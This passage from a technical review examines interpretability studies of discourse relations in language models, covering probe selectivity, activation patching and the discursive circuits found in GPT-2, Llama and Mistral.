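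The labels may also cause errors. Some of the corpora never separated similarities from differences, so their items were labeled inconsistently, which explains many of the probe's errors on Comparison. The probe had trained on thousands of examples, so unlike a prompted model it had ample opportunity to learn the boundary between Explanation and Elaboration. It may have failed because the corpora draw that boundary in different places, because Aya does not represent it, or because the three numbers per head do not capture it.

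### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

The standard objection to probing is that a probing classifier with enough weights can learn to produce the right labels from almost any input that varies from item to item, even if the language model has computed nothing about discourse. The probe for Llama 3 8B has about 1.6 million weights.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how serious this can be. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be a preposition, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those. Nothing about English helps with random tags, so a probe can only memorize them. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

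selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with no hidden layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on nonsense, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Eichin and colleagues used a probe with 512 hidden units. They trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, but Hewitt and Liang found that dropout does not reliably make a probe more selective.

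A control task with random labels may not be enough on its own. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the probed model has random weights, so the control score depends on the model as well as the probe. A convincing study would include both random labels and a randomly initialized model of the same size.

Eichin and colleagues report neither, but some of their other results help show whether the accuracy comes only from the probes. Accuracy ranges from 38% to 58% across models, and BLOOM trails Llama 3 by 6 points at a similar size. If the probes alone were responsible, accuracy should be about the same for every model. The trend with size is less informative, because a larger model usually has more heads, which give its probe more inputs.

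They also tried leaving out some of the numbers. On Aya-23 35B, the full list gave 58.2%, the scores between the arguments alone gave 53.7%, and the scores within each argument alone gave 45.5%. The last figure is surprisingly high for a probe with no direct information about how the arguments connect. The probe could be detecting features of a single argument, such as a verb of speaking or an opening "if". However, Aya processes the second argument after the first, so the scores within the second may reflect the link between the two.

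The transfer between languages is the best evidence against the objection. A probe that had only memorized patterns in English annotation should not reach 49% on Spanish unless the model's attention is similar in the two languages. Random weights are unlikely to produce that similarity, though nobody has checked.

### Information a model may not use

Even a perfectly selective probe would show only that the information is present. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from this. A model's internal values contain many traces of the text, and most of them may have no effect on the next word it produces.

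Conversely, a model may carry information that a prompt fails to bring out. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compares probes with prompts on analogies between stories, and finds that probes can sometimes extract information that prompts cannot. The same may be true of discourse relations. A model could distinguish causes from contrasts internally and still choose the wrong relation name from a list of 17.

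To show that a model uses some piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

### Copying values from "so" to "but"

Miao and Kan did this with their example about Bob. Their prompt offers two endings, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", and asks the model to complete "Bob is hungry" followed by a connective. Activation patching then takes three runs:

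1. **Original run:** the connective is "so". The model should prefer the first ending. The researchers record the values that pass along every connection between its parts, for example from the block in layer 20 to a particular attention head in layer 21.
2. **Counterfactual run:** the connective is "but", and everything else is the same. The model should now prefer the second ending.
3. **Patched run:** the connective is still "but", but the researchers replace the values on one connection with those from the original run.

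They measure the model's preference, L, as its raw score for the original ending minus its raw score for the other one. The effect of a connection *e* is the change in that preference:

g(e) = L(counterfactual run with *e* patched) − L(counterfactual run)

Suppose L is +5 after "so" and −5 after "but". If patching one connection raises L after "but" to −2, that connection's effect is 3. The connection therefore carries information about the connective that influences the choice of ending.

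A model has far too many connections to test one at a time, so Miao and Kan used an approximation called edge attribution patching. For a connection from part *u* to part *v*:

g(e) ≈ (z_u^ori − z_u^cf)ᵀ ∇_v L

The first factor is the difference between the values that *u* sends out in the original and counterfactual runs. The second is the gradient, which measures how much L would change for a small change in each value arriving at *v*. If *u* sends out (0.9, 0.2) after "so" and (0.4, 0.5) after "but", the difference is (0.5, −0.3). With a gradient of (3, −1), the estimated effect is 0.5 × 3 + (−0.3) × (−1) = 1.8. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every connection, which made the search about a thousand times faster.

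For each relation, they averaged these estimates over 32 examples and ranked the connections by the size of their effect. They call the set of highest-ranked connections a discursive circuit.

### Two hundred connections in GPT-2

To test a circuit, Miao and Kan patched its connections all at once and measured faithfulness, which is the preference after patching divided by the preference in the original run. If the preference L is +5 after "so" in the original run and +4.5 in the patched run, faithfulness is 90%. With nothing patched, the model still prefers the other ending, so faithfulness is negative.

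Researchers found circuits for 13 PDTB relations in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model from 2019. On average, patching about 200 connections, roughly 0.2% of the model, restored about 90% of the original preference. Patching the same number of randomly chosen connections had almost no effect, and random patching began to help only beyond 1,000 connections.

A more demanding comparison used a circuit from an unrelated task, in which the model reads that John and Mary are in a bar and that Mary gives a beer to someone, and should answer "John". This circuit levelled off at about 50% faithfulness. Any positive figure means that the model has switched to the original ending, so even the unrelated circuit reversed the choice on average, though by a smaller margin than the discursive circuits. It worked at least as well as the discursive circuits for Conjunction and Equivalence. The discursive circuits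 had the clearest advantage on contrasts, concessions, reasons and results.

The circuits for any two discourse relations share between 80 and 120 of their top 200 connections, but each shares only about 20 with the circuit for the John and Mary task. The overlap could mean that GPT-2 has a general mechanism for discourse, or it could come from the prompts, which all offer two endings to choose from, a choice the John and Mary task lacks. Although the calculation excludes connections that behave identically after "so" and "but", it keeps those that turn a decision into a choice between listed endings. A fairer comparison would use a circuit from another task with two listed endings, where the choice depends on something other than a connective.

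Miao and Kan also looked for circuits for simpler features of language, such as synonyms, negation and words like "could" and "should". In the lower layers, the discursive circuits consist entirely of connections that also serve these features. Connections that serve only discourse appear higher up, mostly running from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20. The results from the Aya probes also point to the middle of the network, although the two studies measured different things in very different models.

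### Transfer to RST and SDRT

Circuits found with PDTB examples also worked on other corpora. With about 200 connections, they nearly matched the circuits that Miao and Kan found separately for GDTB, for RST annotations and for an SDRT corpus of chat. They did worst on SDRT, reaching only about 50% faithfulness with 100 connections. The failures included chat very unlike the Wall Street Journal text in PDTB, such as "yay!!!!!" followed by "I don't care who wins now".

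The researchers suggest that language models may have a shared representation of discourse relations across frameworks. Their test was easier than this claim implies, because they first translated every RST and SDRT relation into a PDTB sense and used the PDTB connective for it. For example, SDRT's Explanation became Reason, with "because", and its Acknowledgement became Equivalence, with "in other words". The model never had to handle a tree, a graph or another framework's distinctions. The results show that the circuit for "because" keeps working in other genres, but they provide little evidence about the frameworks themselves.

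### What the fine-tuning and the written endings may have added

After Miao and Kan trained GPT-2 medium to follow the task's format, it chose correctly for 46% of the original prompts and 58% of the counterfactual ones, about the same as guessing. They then trained it on separate PDTB examples of the task itself, and accuracy rose to 80% on both. The circuits come from this retrained model, so they may reflect either what GPT-2 had learned about "so" and "but" from ordinary text or something it learned during the extra training. GPT-2 large gave similar results with even fewer connections, but it had the same training.

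Another limitation is that only the original endings come from the corpora. GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternatives, with instructions to make the relation as obvious as possible. For contrasts and concessions, the instructions suggested including a negation or another contrastive signal. GPT-2 could therefore have learned to pair "but" with an ending that contains "not", without representing whether a closed canteen matters to someone who is hungry.

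Miao and Kan checked 40 of the generated endings and found them all valid, though simple and predictable. One of them also wrote 65 endings by hand, and the circuits behaved similarly on those, so the results are less likely to depend on GPT-4o-mini's style. The circuits could still be using negation as a shortcut, since people also often use a negation when they write an ending for "but".

### Larger models without extra training

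Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, avoided the need for fine-tuning by using larger models and a simpler choice. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to fill a gap with "able" or "unable". For example, the answer is "able" in "Someone studied hard, so they were ___ to pass the exam", but "unable" if "yet" replaces "so". Without any examples in the prompt, Llama reached an F1 of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80.

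The connective alone does not determine the answer, because some sentences begin with something bad. When the first clause says that someone broke rules, "so" should be followed by "unable to join the team". The model has to combine the connective with the meaning of the first clause, much as in the invented-word tests. But models of this size were at about chance on concessions when the words were invented, so Llama's success with "yet" may depend on knowing what usually happens to people who study or break rules.

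Bhattacharyya and Wein copied values between the "so" and "yet" versions at one token and one layer at a time. Copying them at the connective changed the answer only in the early and middle layers. Copying them at the final token had little effect in the early layers but reversed the answer from about layer 15 of 32 onward. They conclude that the early layers represent the local meaning of the connective and that the middle layers determine the answer.

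The second conclusion is better supported than the first. In the earliest layers, the values at the connective represent little more than the word itself, so replacing them amounts to replacing "so" with "yet", which is bound to change the answer. The experiment does establish when the information moves. By the middle of the network, it has reached the final token, and changing the values at the connective no longer affects the answer.

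They also ranked Llama's connections by edge attribution and kept the top 1,000. When they added examples to the prompt, only 51% of those connections stayed the same, and for verbs with a negative meaning, such as "breaks", 34% did. A circuit may therefore depend partly on the prompt. Miao and Kan used a single prompt format, so their circuits could be just as sensitive to wording.

### Relations with no connective to swap

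Unlike probing, patching can establish that a connection causes the model to change its answer in a given set of sentences. But the sentences in both patching studies contain a connective, so the circuits do not show how a model infers a relation without one.

Miao and Kan ran one experiment without connectives. They had GPT-4o-mini write 100 pairs of sentences whose relation is unclear, in the style of "Girls like math" followed by "Boys like sports", which a reader might take as a contrast or as two similar facts. They then disrupted each relation's circuit by inserting values from an unrelated sentence, and measured how quickly the model's preference for the second sentence collapsed. Disrupting the comparison circuits had the fastest effect, at about 50 connections. The equivalence circuits took about 100, and the conjunction circuits had little influence.

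Miao and Kan see this as evidence that the model may be biased towards reading such pairs as contrasts. They may be right, but the circuits for comparison may simply contain connections that matter for predicting any sentence. To find out, they would need to run the same test on pairs that clearly express a cause or an example. If the circuits for comparison had the fastest effect there too, the original result would not be evidence of a bias towards contrast.

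A direct test of implicit relations would change an event instead of a connective, as in the two stories in which Max falls and John either pushes him or helps him up. Researchers could ask a model which event happened first, then copy its internal values from one story to the other. If copying the values at a connection reversed the answer, that connection would be part of how the model infers the order of events. If the same connections also mattered when "because" or "then" marked the order, that would be good evidence that the model treats implicit and explicit relations alike.
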